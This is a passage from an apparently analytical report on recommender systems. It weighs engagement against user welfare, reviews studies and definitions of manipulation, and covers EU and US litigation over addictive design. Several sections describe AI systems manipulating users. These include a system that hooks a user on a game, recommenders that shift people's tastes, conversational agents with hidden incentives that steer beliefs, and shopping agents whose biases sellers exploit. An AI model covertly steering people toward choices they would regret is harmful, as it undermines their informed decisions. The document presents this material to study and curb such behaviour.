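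Willingness to pay measures amusement, information and lost sleep on a single scale. But it depends on income, and people often name a price without having to pay it. Requiring real payments solves only the second problem. Even then, a naive user who expects every visit to be worthwhile will pay to keep an app that makes them worse off.

Long-run retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, accounts for those who quit, whom a survey inside the app never reaches. But it doesn't separate habit from satisfaction. Bakhshi and colleagues' model predicted whether users would return the next day with 78% accuracy without a survey answer and 83% with the answer about returning. Adding the "worth your time" answer left accuracy at 78%. Habitual users know they will be back tomorrow, so an accurate forecast of returning isn't evidence that the video did them any good. The "worth your time" result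 also doesn't show that worthwhile videos have no effect on retention, since one video among dozens can hardly determine whether someone opens the app the next day.

An experiment can also turn off personalised ranking, usually by showing posts in chronological order. This measures the benefit of the ranking over that alternative, but not whether either feed is better than none. Turning off the whole service for some users addresses that question, because it compares the app with whatever they would otherwise do. But someone who leaves while their friends stay loses contact with them, which wouldn't happen in the same way if everyone left. Users also feel the discomfort of breaking a habit in the first weeks.

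### Twitter's engagement ranking

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared two rankings of the same users' feeds in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their engagement-ranked timeline, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which timeline each came from. For each one, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

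| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| User wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| User wants tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |

The standard deviation measures how much users' average ratings differ from one another. A fall of 0.18 standard deviations would move a typical user from the middle of the distribution to about the 43rd percentile. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform, yet users considered the feed barely better overall and its political part worse.

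Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user most wanted to see. This timeline was bound to score best on whether users wanted to see its tweets, so only its other effects are informative. It contained less anger and made readers happier. It was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Agan and colleagues had found that Facebook's feed favoured people's own racial or religious group more than their ratings did. On Twitter, people's considered ratings favoured their own political side, so some favouritism may be deliberate.

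The algorithm had influenced whom people followed, so the chronological timeline isn't a pure baseline. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Half of the tweets available for the third timeline had come from the engagement ranking.

### Recommending what people would ideally read

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) tested a recommender based on people's ideal preferences. They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They trained a separate model to predict each of the two answers. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles and then received one recommendation from the other ten. Depending on their group, they received the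 article they were predicted to actually want most, the one they were predicted to ideally want most, or a random one.

The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models recommended different articles. For example, the ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to recommend an article about a paternity scandal.

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
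|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (scale of 1 to 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People also said they would pay 19% more a month for the ideal service, although nobody actually had to pay. Both kinds of recommendation did better than a random article on every measure, so even the recommendations designed for engagement helped people to some extent.

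Everyone read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it. This keeps the comparison fair but leaves out the benefit lost when people decline a recommendation. Suppose a score of 1 for feeling better off means no benefit, and people who decline get nothing. The ideal article then gives 40% of people a benefit of 2.91, or 1.16 on average, and the actual one gives 52% of people 2.20, or 1.14, so the ideal article's advantage almost disappears. As in the enrichment model, which recommendation is better then depends on what people do when they decline.

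The outcome measures also resemble the target. Someone who thinks they ought to read about personal finance will probably say that doing so made them better off, whether or not they save any money. Enjoyment also fell, and whether that outweighs the gains depends on which preferences count.

### Gains from personalised shopping

The best evidence that personalisation helps people comes from a large randomised experiment at an online retailer, reported in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024). Some customers saw products in an order tailored to them, while others all saw the same bestseller ranking. Personalisation led customers to search and buy more.

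More purchases could mean only that the retailer had become better at selling. Donnelly and colleagues therefore fitted a model of how customers search, and used it to work out the retailer's aims and the consumer surplus, which is what a purchase is worth to the buyer minus its price. For example, someone who would pay up to $60 for a lamp and buys it for $45 gains $15. If a better ranking leads them to a lamp worth $70 to them at the same price, they gain $25. The researchers found that the retailer's algorithm favoured profitable products, but personalisation still raised consumer surplus substantially. Uğurel and Yabe (2026) report in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* that some customers gained much more than others.

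These gains are based on revealed preference, since the model infers a lamp's value from what people click and buy. It would count an impulse purchase as a gain even if the buyer regretted it the next day. This is probably a smaller problem in a shop than in a feed, because purchases cost money and people can often reconsider before paying. Return rates and later reviews would help check for such regret.

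### Re-ranked feeds and user control

Researchers outside the platforms can now re-rank a live feed through a browser extension. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) did this for 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, from September 2024 to February 2025. Four of the five rankings they tested were meant to reduce political hostility, for example by promoting constructive posts. The fifth added reliable news to improve people's knowledge of current events.

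On average, the five new rankings reduced the index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so replacing a platform's own ranking doesn't have to reduce the time people spend on it. Users reported slightly worse experiences (by 0.038 standard deviations), and their well-being didn't detectably change. The decline in experience came mainly from the ranking that added news and the one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. Both added content from accounts people didn't follow, which may have displaced posts they valued.

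These rankings were designed to serve social goals, not what users said they wanted, so the result doesn't test stated preferences. It does show that a feed can be better for society and slightly worse for the person reading it. The extension worked only on desktop computers, which probably weakened every effect. Six months was long enough for people to get used to the change, which industry experience suggests takes about three months. Most of the platforms' tests described below lasted a week or two.

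Other experiments build feeds from what users say they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people preferred a feed based on an interview about their wishes 48% of the time, preferred the baseline feed 29% of the time, and otherwise had no preference. When the feed was based on a structured form instead, people preferred it about as often as the baseline (33% against 28%). The method a platform uses to ask users may therefore matter as much as asking them at all. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds, which resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than random feeds did. This comparison measures how much the two feeds differ, but not which one leaves people better off.

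*SwitchTube* (2026) tested two versions of a YouTube app, one built around search (Focus) and one around recommendations (Explore). Participants spent a median of 145 minutes in Focus, compared with 117 in Explore, and rated Focus higher for satisfaction, control and fit with their goals. Only 37% of the goals named in a survey were about spending less time on YouTube, so treating less screen time as better would have ranked the two versions incorrectly for many people. But more control isn't always better. *PILOT* (2025) let people write rules for their feeds on the social network Bluesky, and found that they also needed to see what the system had recorded about them and check its effects.

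### Correcting a log with a rare signal

A platform can't interview every user, but a small amount of trustworthy feedback can show how to interpret the rest of the logged behavior. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) do this with an anchor variable, a rare action whose link to value is known in advance. On Twitter, they used the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value.

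In the simplest case, pressing the button depends only on whether the user values the notification. Then, for any behaviour such as a click,

$$P(\text{not valued} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{press} \mid \text{behaviour})}{P(\text{press} \mid \text{not valued})}$$

Suppose Twitter sends 10,000 notifications, and users value half of them and press the button 500 times. All 500 presses are on the 5,000 notifications they don't value, so users press the button on 10% of those.

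| Behaviour | Notifications | Presses | Estimated number not valued | Estimated share valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No click | 6,000 | 380 | 3,800 | 37% |
| Click | 4,000 | 120 | 1,200 | 70% |
| Click and reply | 400 | 2 | 20 | 95% |

The last row is a subset of the row above it. A ranking model can now treat a reply as stronger evidence of value than a click, without an engineer choosing the weights. The starting assumption that users value half of the notifications matters little here. If they valued 80%, the estimates would be 88% for clicks and 98% for replies, so a reply would still be the stronger evidence.

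The assumption that pressing the button depends only on value matters more. Milli and colleagues found that people often open a notification to see what it is before pressing the button. If users press it on 20% of the unvalued notifications they have clicked, the 120 presses imply only 600 unvalued clicks, and the share of clicks that are valued rises from 70% to 85%. When the researchers left the link between clicking and pressing out of their model, it estimated a 32% chance that a user valued a notification they clicked, which made a click look like evidence against value. With the link included, the estimates were 65% for a click, 77% for watching a video and 93% for a reply.

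To estimate how clicks relate to value, the researchers compared notifications sent at random with notifications chosen by an algorithm. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They call this method rough. If the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, the method would wrongly count some of its success as value.

An anchor also has to be free of the bias it is meant to correct. Few people will press "See less often" on a clip while they are enjoying it against their better judgement, so the method could score that clip highly. A survey answer from the next day would be a better anchor for such content. Milli and colleagues checked only whether the estimates formed a sensible order, and they recommend also comparing them with surveys. Explicit feedback can contradict engagement. In 2022, Meta reported that some people like a post and then ask to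 see less of that kind.

### Survey-trained ranking at platforms

Several platforms now train a model on the few survey answers they receive, use it to predict how other users would answer, and add the predictions to the ranking. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on answers to the question about interests. Meta found that only 48% of the videos its earlier rules labelled as matching a user's interests did match them. The survey model raised this to 63%, so more than a third of its positive predictions are still wrong.

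Bakhshi and colleagues instead predict who will say they are likely to return for more. Their system raises the scores of videos with a predicted probability above 0.76, lowers the scores of those below 0.38, and leaves the rest unchanged. At Kuaishou, Li and colleagues train a separate part of the network on survey answers so that the far more numerous clicks don't outweigh them, then train the main ranking to agree with it. They cite earlier work at Google that collected satisfaction questionnaires.

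| Test | Change in use | Change in users' feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook Reels, interest question, over 10 million users | Total engagement +5.2% | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.8% |
| Meta, question about returning, 14 days | Sessions per user +0.03%, likes +0.17% | "Not interested" −2.6%, reported content −1.4% |
| Kuaishou, satisfaction question, 7 days, two settings | Watch time +0.56% and +0.46% | "Satisfied" +0.9% and +0.5%, "dissatisfied" −0.7% and −1.1% |

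The changes appear to be relative, so if half of all ratings on Reels were high before, a 5.4% rise would bring the share to about 53%. This gain is modest per person but large across a system with so many users.

None of these tests included questions about users' evenings, their sleep or whether they were glad to have opened the app. Each platform trained its ranking on answers to one question, and Meta's Reels test and Kuaishou's test then used much the same question to measure success. Li and colleagues also validate their survey by showing that satisfied viewers watch and like more. This agreement suggests that users didn't answer carelessly, but the survey is most useful where users' answers don't match their logged behaviour. Because the models predict answers from logged behaviour, they can't distinguish users who behave alike but feel differently.

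### Where use and welfare part

Use and feedback improved together in all three platform tests, which is good evidence that some improvements serve both the company and its users. The tests can't show how much use and feedback conflict, or how many improvements a company has turned down, because companies mostly launch and publicise changes that don't reduce use. If a survey model produced ten possible rankings and four of them made users happier while cutting watch time, those four would be the least likely to appear in an engineering post.

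The clearest conflicts between engagement and user welfare were found by researchers who didn't need to protect engagement. They involve content that people react to but don't want more of, such as angry political tweets, and choices that differ from the ones people would ideally make. Even in these cases the gaps are moderate, at 0.18 standard deviations for political tweets and 0.7 points out of 7 for how much better off people felt after one article. The engagement-driven ranking did slightly better for tweets in general, and the personalised ranking did substantially better for shopping.

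An average can also hide harm to a smaller group. If a change makes 90% of users better off by 0.1 standard deviations and the other 10% worse off by 0.5, the average still rises by 0.04. The people most at risk are probably those who regularly stay longer than they intended. Heavy use alone is a poor way to find them because session length only weakly predicts regret. A platform can instead compare planned with actual session lengths, survey the people it identifies the next day, and report their results separately. It should also keep surveying people who stop using the app, because otherwise a ranking that drives away its unhappiest users will appear to raise satisfaction.

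## Judging manipulation and applying the law

A recommender that has learned when people choose badly can steer them away from those situations or toward them. Most people would call the second use manipulation. But researchers and legislators define manipulation differently, so the same feed can meet one definition but not another.

### Choosing badly by one's own values

Armstrong and Mindermann, whose theorems show that behaviour alone can't separate values from biases, discuss manipulation in an appendix. They worry that a system could influence people with manipulative adverts, then take their purchases as evidence that they really like the products. They say that an action "overrides" a person's values when it puts the person in a situation where their own way of choosing leads to high regret. Regret is how far the result falls short, by the person's original values, of the best one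 the system could have brought about. A manipulative advert causes high regret, but an informative one doesn't.

The late-night viewer with a β of 0.8 values clips at 10 and sleep at 11, so at noon they plan to go to bed, but at 11 p.m. they give in. A notification at that hour gets them to watch, and they lose 1 unit by their noon values. If sleep were worth 9, they would lose nothing and the same notification wouldn't count as an override, and in both cases the company's intentions make no difference.

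This definition has no natural zero point. An app that could help the viewer choose perfectly, but doesn't, also leaves them with regret, so Armstrong and Mindermann concede that it counts as overriding the viewer too. The definition also permits a system to take over someone's decisions if it makes them all correctly, because that would leave no regret. They admit that they have not captured ideas such as self-determination.

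They also show that a system can have a reason to override people even if its only goal is to serve their values. Suppose the system is 99% sure what a user values, and by those values, leaving the user alone is worth 10 and getting them hooked on a simple game is worth 8. But there is a 1% chance that the user's new enthusiasm for the game would show what they truly value, and then the game is worth 300 because those values are so easy to satisfy. The expected value of the game is 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 300 = 10.92, which is more than 10, so the system chooses the game.

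### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four criteria that earlier definitions of manipulation use in different combinations, but does not settle on one definition.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. To find such incentives, an analyst can draw a diagram of what affects what and check whether any path leads from the recommendation to the reward through the user's future state. Such a path exists if the recommender maximises a month of watch time, but not if it is rewarded only for the next click. Carroll and colleagues point out that platforms have considered optimising long-term measures partly to get rid of clickbait, yet a longer horizon gives a system more opportunity to change the user slowly. Engineers can create the same pressure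 to change users without a long horizon if they keep retraining a short-term model and launching whichever version earns most.

A system with an incentive to manipulate may never act on it, for example because it has too little data. Carroll and colleagues therefore consider intent. They attribute intent to a system if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The system doesn't need to be conscious or have a theory of the user's mind. Intent distinguishes a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a harmful suggestion made while the system was trying things at random. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent.

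Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It separates manipulation from persuasion, which people notice and accept, and from coercion, which they notice but don't accept. But users can be unaware of many things, including the ranking method, the training data and whether a recommender is running at all, and it isn't clear which of these should count towards covertness. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) instead emphasises whether the system's objective is hidden from the user. Under that definition, a feed whose users know that it maximises watch time might not be manipulative, even if it does this very effectively.

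Judging whether a recommender has harmed users requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Comparing users with their earlier selves would count every change as harm, including what they learn from the news. Comparing them with people who have no recommender requires defining "no recommender", which could mean a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no app. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this definition would classify a tutoring program as manipulative for changing what pupils believe about mathematics.

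### Bypassing deliberation

A fifth proposal is to judge influence by whether it bypasses rational deliberation. According to Carroll and colleagues, Kenton and others count this among the harms that make influence manipulative. The test fits autoplay well, because the next episode starts before the viewer has decided whether to watch it. It also covers a moving story, as Kenton and others acknowledge, and graphic smoking warnings, which may work through disgust without telling smokers anything new.

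The proposals agree about some cases and disagree about others:

| Case | Leads to regret by the person's own values | Incentivised, covert and harmful | Bypasses deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic enrolment in a savings plan the worker wants | No | No, because it does no harm | Yes |
| Autoplay that keeps a viewer up past a planned bedtime | Yes | Yes, if the viewer doesn't realise what the design is for | Yes |
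| True stories about plane crashes, told to stop someone flying | Yes, if the trip was worthwhile | Yes | Not entirely, since the listener reasons from a misleading sample |
| A tutoring program that reorders exercises at the pupil's request | No | No | No |

A builder who relied on the last column would have to give up the savings default, even though it helps people. The first column is closest to what a fitted bias model can measure, but using it requires finding out what people value, which is difficult. Covertness is easier to reduce than to define, and a platform can start by telling users what their feed maximises.

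### Manipulation without a model of motives

Whether a system can manipulate people without representing their motives depends largely on whether manipulation requires targeting a vulnerability. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition by Susser and others in which a manipulator influences someone intentionally and covertly by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". A click predictor with no variable for anger, impulse or fatigue can't target any of them. If it promotes angry posts because their wording predicts clicks, it can still cause harm, as a badly designed road junction can. Under this definition, any manipulation would have to come from the people who built the system or kept it running.

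The other answer is to judge manipulation by what happens to the user. The override definition refers only to the person's choices and values, so a system that understands neither can meet it. Carroll and colleagues similarly say a system can have intent without a theory of mind. They consider it plausible that recommenders have already learned to promote angry posts and clickbait because these raise engagement, though network effects and the supply of such posts probably explain part of the pattern.

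The second answer is more useful for protecting people, since a viewer loses the same sleep either way, but the first still matters for blame. Even for blame, Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Baron's argument that a manipulator needs only to have an aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. A company that maximises watch time and ignores warnings about its effects could meet that condition even if its software represents only clicks.

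A builder can test whether a recommender targets users' weaknesses without looking inside the system. The builder trains it on simulated users who accept anything during a weak hour at 11 p.m., then trains it again with that hour moved to 3 p.m. If the notifications also move to 3 p.m., the recommender is tracking the weakness, whether or not it has an internal variable for it.

### Steering choices in the laboratory

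In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) showed how much a model of choice can do without an explicit account of motives. They trained a neural network to predict people's choices in simple tasks, then trained a second program to steer that network towards a chosen behaviour. They tested the second program on new people.

In one task, people repeatedly chose between two options that sometimes paid a reward. The program had to assign the same number of rewards to both options but could control their timing. People picked the option it was promoting about 70% of the time. In another task, people had to press a key for one symbol and hold back for another, and the program increased their mistakes by nearly a quarter just by changing the order of the symbols. In an investment game, it played the partner who decides how much money to return. It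 succeeded both when its goal was to earn as much as possible and when it was to make the two players' earnings equal.

The last result matters for judging such models because the same method produced both a selfish partner and a fair one. The experiments also have clear limits. Participants had no reason to care which option they picked, so moving them to 70% was harmless, and easier than making someone abandon a film they wanted to see. The program also controlled every reward in the task, whereas a recommender controls only what people see.

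### Changing what people want

A recommender can also change people's tastes and then satisfy the new ones. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compares a recommender trained for engagement with one that is also penalized for shifting users' preferences. The users were simulated, so the researchers could judge the same recommendations by three sets of preferences: the users' final ones, their initial ones, and the ones they would have developed under random recommendations.

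| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | Engagement only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current, after the recommender's influence | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The first recommender is excellent by the preferences users have after it changes them, but worthless by their original preferences. The improvement in the second and third rows is partly by design, since the penalty pushes the recommender in that direction. The more informative result is that the score an ordinary platform would measure falls by 30%.

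The recommenders in the table trained with full knowledge of how the simulated users change. When the recommenders had to learn this from data, the sums were 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it. The researchers' estimates were 7.17 and 15.15. A team that relied on such estimates would have picked the right recommender but underestimated the gap between the two by about a third.

The penalty also depends on a theory of how tastes change. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei et al., 2022) argues that researchers should take that theory from psychology, and models three known effects. People come to like what they see often (mere exposure), they repeat what has rewarded them (operant conditioning), and their enjoyment drifts back to its usual level after a good or bad experience (hedonic adaptation).

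These effects can imply very different amounts of influence. Suppose a viewer's liking for cookery programmes is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each programme closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1. After ten programmes, mere exposure has raised their liking to 0.72. If each programme instead raises their enjoyment only briefly, it returns to 0.2, and a platform that penalised itself for a shift of 0.52 would avoid recommendations that cause no lasting change. In one of the simulations by Curmei and colleagues, measures of engagement and diversity could not be used to tell whether a recommender was serving its users well. Neither the example nor the simulation establishes how much recommenders change people's tastes in practice.

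### When more data leaves users worse off

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models when a seller who knows more about products fails to make better matches, contrary to what economists usually expect. In the model, a platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products, and the user slowly learns how good each one is. Some products are "glossy", meaning that for a while they seem better than they are. The platform learns which ones are glossy from similar users. In *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, an article from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, Makhdoumi gives impulse buying as an example of a force that platforms can predict and use for gain.

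In a much simpler example of the mechanism, a user visits a shop ten times. A good product is worth 13 a visit to them and a glossy one is worth 2, but they pay whatever a product seems to be worth. This price starts at 4 and rises by 1 after each visit with the good product and by 2 after each visit with the glossy one. When the user realizes what the glossy product is really worth, the shop has to switch to the good product, and the price starts again at 4.

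If the shop sells the good product throughout, it earns 85. If the gloss lasts two visits, starting with the glossy product earns only 70, so a shop that can tell the products apart sells the good one. If the gloss lasts eight visits, starting with the glossy product earns 97. The table gives the user's total gain, which is the products' worth minus what the user paid. A shop without data starts with one of the two products at random.

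| How long the gloss lasts | Shop without data | Shop with data |
|---|---|---|
| Two visits | 41.5 | 45 |
| Eight visits | −5 | −55 |

Data helps the user in the first row and hurts them in the second. Acemoglu and colleagues prove the same pattern in their own model, and they also find that having more products can make the manipulation worse. In the shop example, both strategies earn 85 when the gloss lasts seven visits. If the shop has a second glossy product to offer when the first one fades, it earns 88 by never selling the good product.

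The model contains no measurements of real platforms, so we can't use it to determine which row describes a given service, but it does suggest what to measure. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a Brookings Institution summary of the work, treats users' quick correction of their mistakes as equivalent to short-lived gloss. A video service could therefore measure how many evenings pass before viewers stop choosing clips they rate badly the next day. Showing people their own next-day ratings might shorten that time.

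### Agents that advise and shop

Systems can also steer people through conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* builds on an experiment by Shen and others in which agents with hidden incentives measurably changed people's beliefs during everyday advice conversations. The changes were short-term, and a changed belief doesn't necessarily lead to a bad decision. But an assistant that favours one shop when recommending headphones would meet most of the definitions above, since its objective is hidden and the customer has asked for help.

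When an AI agent shops for people, its own biases affect what they get. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah and colleagues, 2025) tested agents built on several language models in a mock online store with randomly varied positions, prices and labels. The agents favoured certain positions on the page, which differed by model. They avoided products labelled as sponsored and preferred those endorsed by the platform. Sellers could gain considerable market share by slightly changing a product's description. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market of buying and selling agents, making the first offer gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did.

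Both studies tested models from 2025, and the particular biases will have changed since, but the problem for anyone fitting a choice model remains. If a customer's agent buys from the top of the list, the log will show a position effect that comes from the agent, not the customer, and a recommender trained on that log will learn to fit the agent's choices. A team should record whether a person or an agent made each choice and fit the two separately. A seller who exploits an agent's bias bypasses the customer's deliberation completely, because the customer never sees the page.

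### European law

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited two kinds of manipulation since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, either actual or reasonably likely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

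The word "purposefully" again raises the question of intent. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a comment on the draft Act, proposed that "purposefully" should mean a systematic pattern of behaviour in pursuit of an outcome, so that a system could act purposefully without thinking like a person. The final Act does not require an intention to cause harm, as its recitals explain, and a distorting effect is enough. A recommender that represents no motives could therefore fall under the ban, but a court would still have to decide whether its techniques were purposefully manipulative.

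For most recommenders, significant harm is the harder condition to meet. One night of short sleep is unlikely to qualify, but the recitals mention harm that accumulates over time. Article 5(1)(b) also does not list present bias as a vulnerability, so it gives no special protection to an adult with a β of 0.5, while a 13-year-old is protected because of age.

The Digital Services Act applies to online platforms whether or not they use AI. Four of its rules bear on recommenders:

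- Article 25 forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It leaves out practices already covered by consumer and data protection law.
- Article 27 requires platforms to state in plain language the main parameters of their recommender systems and the reasons for their relative importance.
- Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling.
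- Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including serious harm to physical and mental well-being.

The last of these supports the most important European case so far. On 10 July 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* that Meta had not adequately assessed or reduced the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It argued that these features put the brain into "autopilot mode", which is close to what psychologists call automatic behaviour. It also found that Meta had disregarded information about how long minors used the apps at night, and that users could easily dismiss its time management tools.

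The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommender less focused on engagement. Meta can reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026. On 3 December 2026, the Commission announced a further preliminary finding against Meta, which concerns scam advertisements and does not change the design case.

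*Press-Release Governance* (2026), a commentary on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, calls the July finding's legal basis "contestable" and describes the announcement as largely strategic and symbolic. "Less engagement-oriented" is also hard to comply with as it stands, because a platform could halve the weight on likes and double the weight on comments, and there would be no agreed way to tell whether it had complied.

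### American cases

American claims have relied mostly on negligence and consumer protection, which don't require a definition of manipulation. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided the first of several test cases. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said that she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, the jurors found that YouTube was negligent in its "design or operation", that this was a substantial factor in harming her, and that the company knew or should have known that the design was likely to be dangerous to minors.

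The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta to pay 70% and YouTube 30%, and found that both companies had acted with malice, as KFI AM 640 reported in *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether Liability Case* (2026). Another $3 million in punitive damages brought the total to $6 million. In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to set the verdict aside. According to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, she found substantial evidence that the design had caused the harm regardless of what the plaintiff watched. Fortune (2026) reported in July that both companies had appealed.

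A larger case against Meta, brought by state attorneys general, went to trial in federal court in California on 18 August 2026 and settled eight days later for up to $17 billion over ten years. The Georgia Attorney General's Office, in *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (2026), lists 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories as parties. The judge approved the settlement the day it was reached, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Because the case settled, no jury decided whether Meta's design had harmed young people in general.

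The terms resemble the remedies for self-control problems in earlier sections. The California Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), describes a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Teenagers can also choose a feed that isn't personalised, and an independent auditor will check compliance. If other platforms accept similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. That condition makes sense if teenagers would otherwise spend the time on another app, as the adults in the phone experiment did with about half the time they saved.

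The second Los Angeles test case ended without a verdict. Snap settled during jury selection in early November 2026, and CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* reports that Alphabet, Meta and TikTok had already settled. Only a few juries have therefore considered the theory of addictive design, and the appeals could still change the result of the best-known case.

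### Disputed addiction and protected speech

Critics of these cases dispute the science. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has no entry for social media addiction, and the World Health Organization's classification recognises gaming disorder but has no equivalent for social media. Heavy use may result from depression as well as cause it. A judge who finds substantial evidence for a verdict has decided only that a reasonable jury could reach it. The estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use measures overuse by people's own standards, not illness.

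The objection is strongest against claims that a feed made a particular person ill. It is weaker against the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to assess and reduce risks to well-being, and against a builder's own standard that people shouldn't regularly stay longer than they meant to, because neither requires a diagnosis.

The other main objection is that ranking is editorial judgement, which the First Amendment of the US Constitution protects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it compiles and organises other people's posts according to its own standards. But it did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave, without applying any content standards. A recommender that ranks purely by predicted engagement may be such a feed, while one that also demotes hoaxes or promotes constructive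 posts looks more like an editor.

Meta and YouTube also relied on Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what users post. Judge Kuhl rejected both defences because the claim concerned design, not content. According to MediaPost, a Meta spokesperson replied that the plaintiffs were trying to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment.

Design and content are harder to separate than the ruling suggests. How hard a feed is to stop using depends on the items in it, and autoplay would keep few people watching if every video were dull. A recommender combines design and content because it chooses content for its effect on use. The companies' defences are also in tension. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court reasoned that if a platform's recommendations are its own expression, Section 230 doesn't protect those recommendations, because it covers only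 other people's speech.

### What a builder should be able to show

Because of these disputes, builders have no single definition to satisfy. Under most of the definitions, though, it would help to record what the system optimised, which biases its builders modelled, and how they checked whether it exploited those biases.

The record of what the system optimised should include the formula, its weights, the period over which the system counts rewards, and every change to these. It should also include the measure used to decide which versions to launch. If a company trains its model to predict satisfaction but launches only the versions that raise watch time, it is optimising watch time.

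For each bias in the model, the builder should record how they estimated it, for which users, and what the system may do with it. A builder who estimates β to set it to 1 when ranking should be able to show that no other team uses the same estimate to time notifications. The record should also name the biases that nobody modelled explicitly, because a flexible network can learn these from the hour, the device and the user's recent activity.

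Checking for exploitation takes an experiment or a comparison. Suppose two groups of users rate late-night clips equally badly the next day, but the feed gives clips 20% of the slots for people with a β near 1 and 35% for people with a β near 0.6. The second group doesn't find the clips more worthwhile, so the recommender is exploiting their weakness. The builder can also retrain the ranking without the hour and the autoplay setting as inputs. If watch time falls by 4% and next-day ratings stay the same, that 4% probably came from catching people at weak moments. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users in advance how much time they want to spend on the service over the next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. They warn that a platform has a conflict of interest over some of the answers, which is a good reason to let an outsider run the survey.

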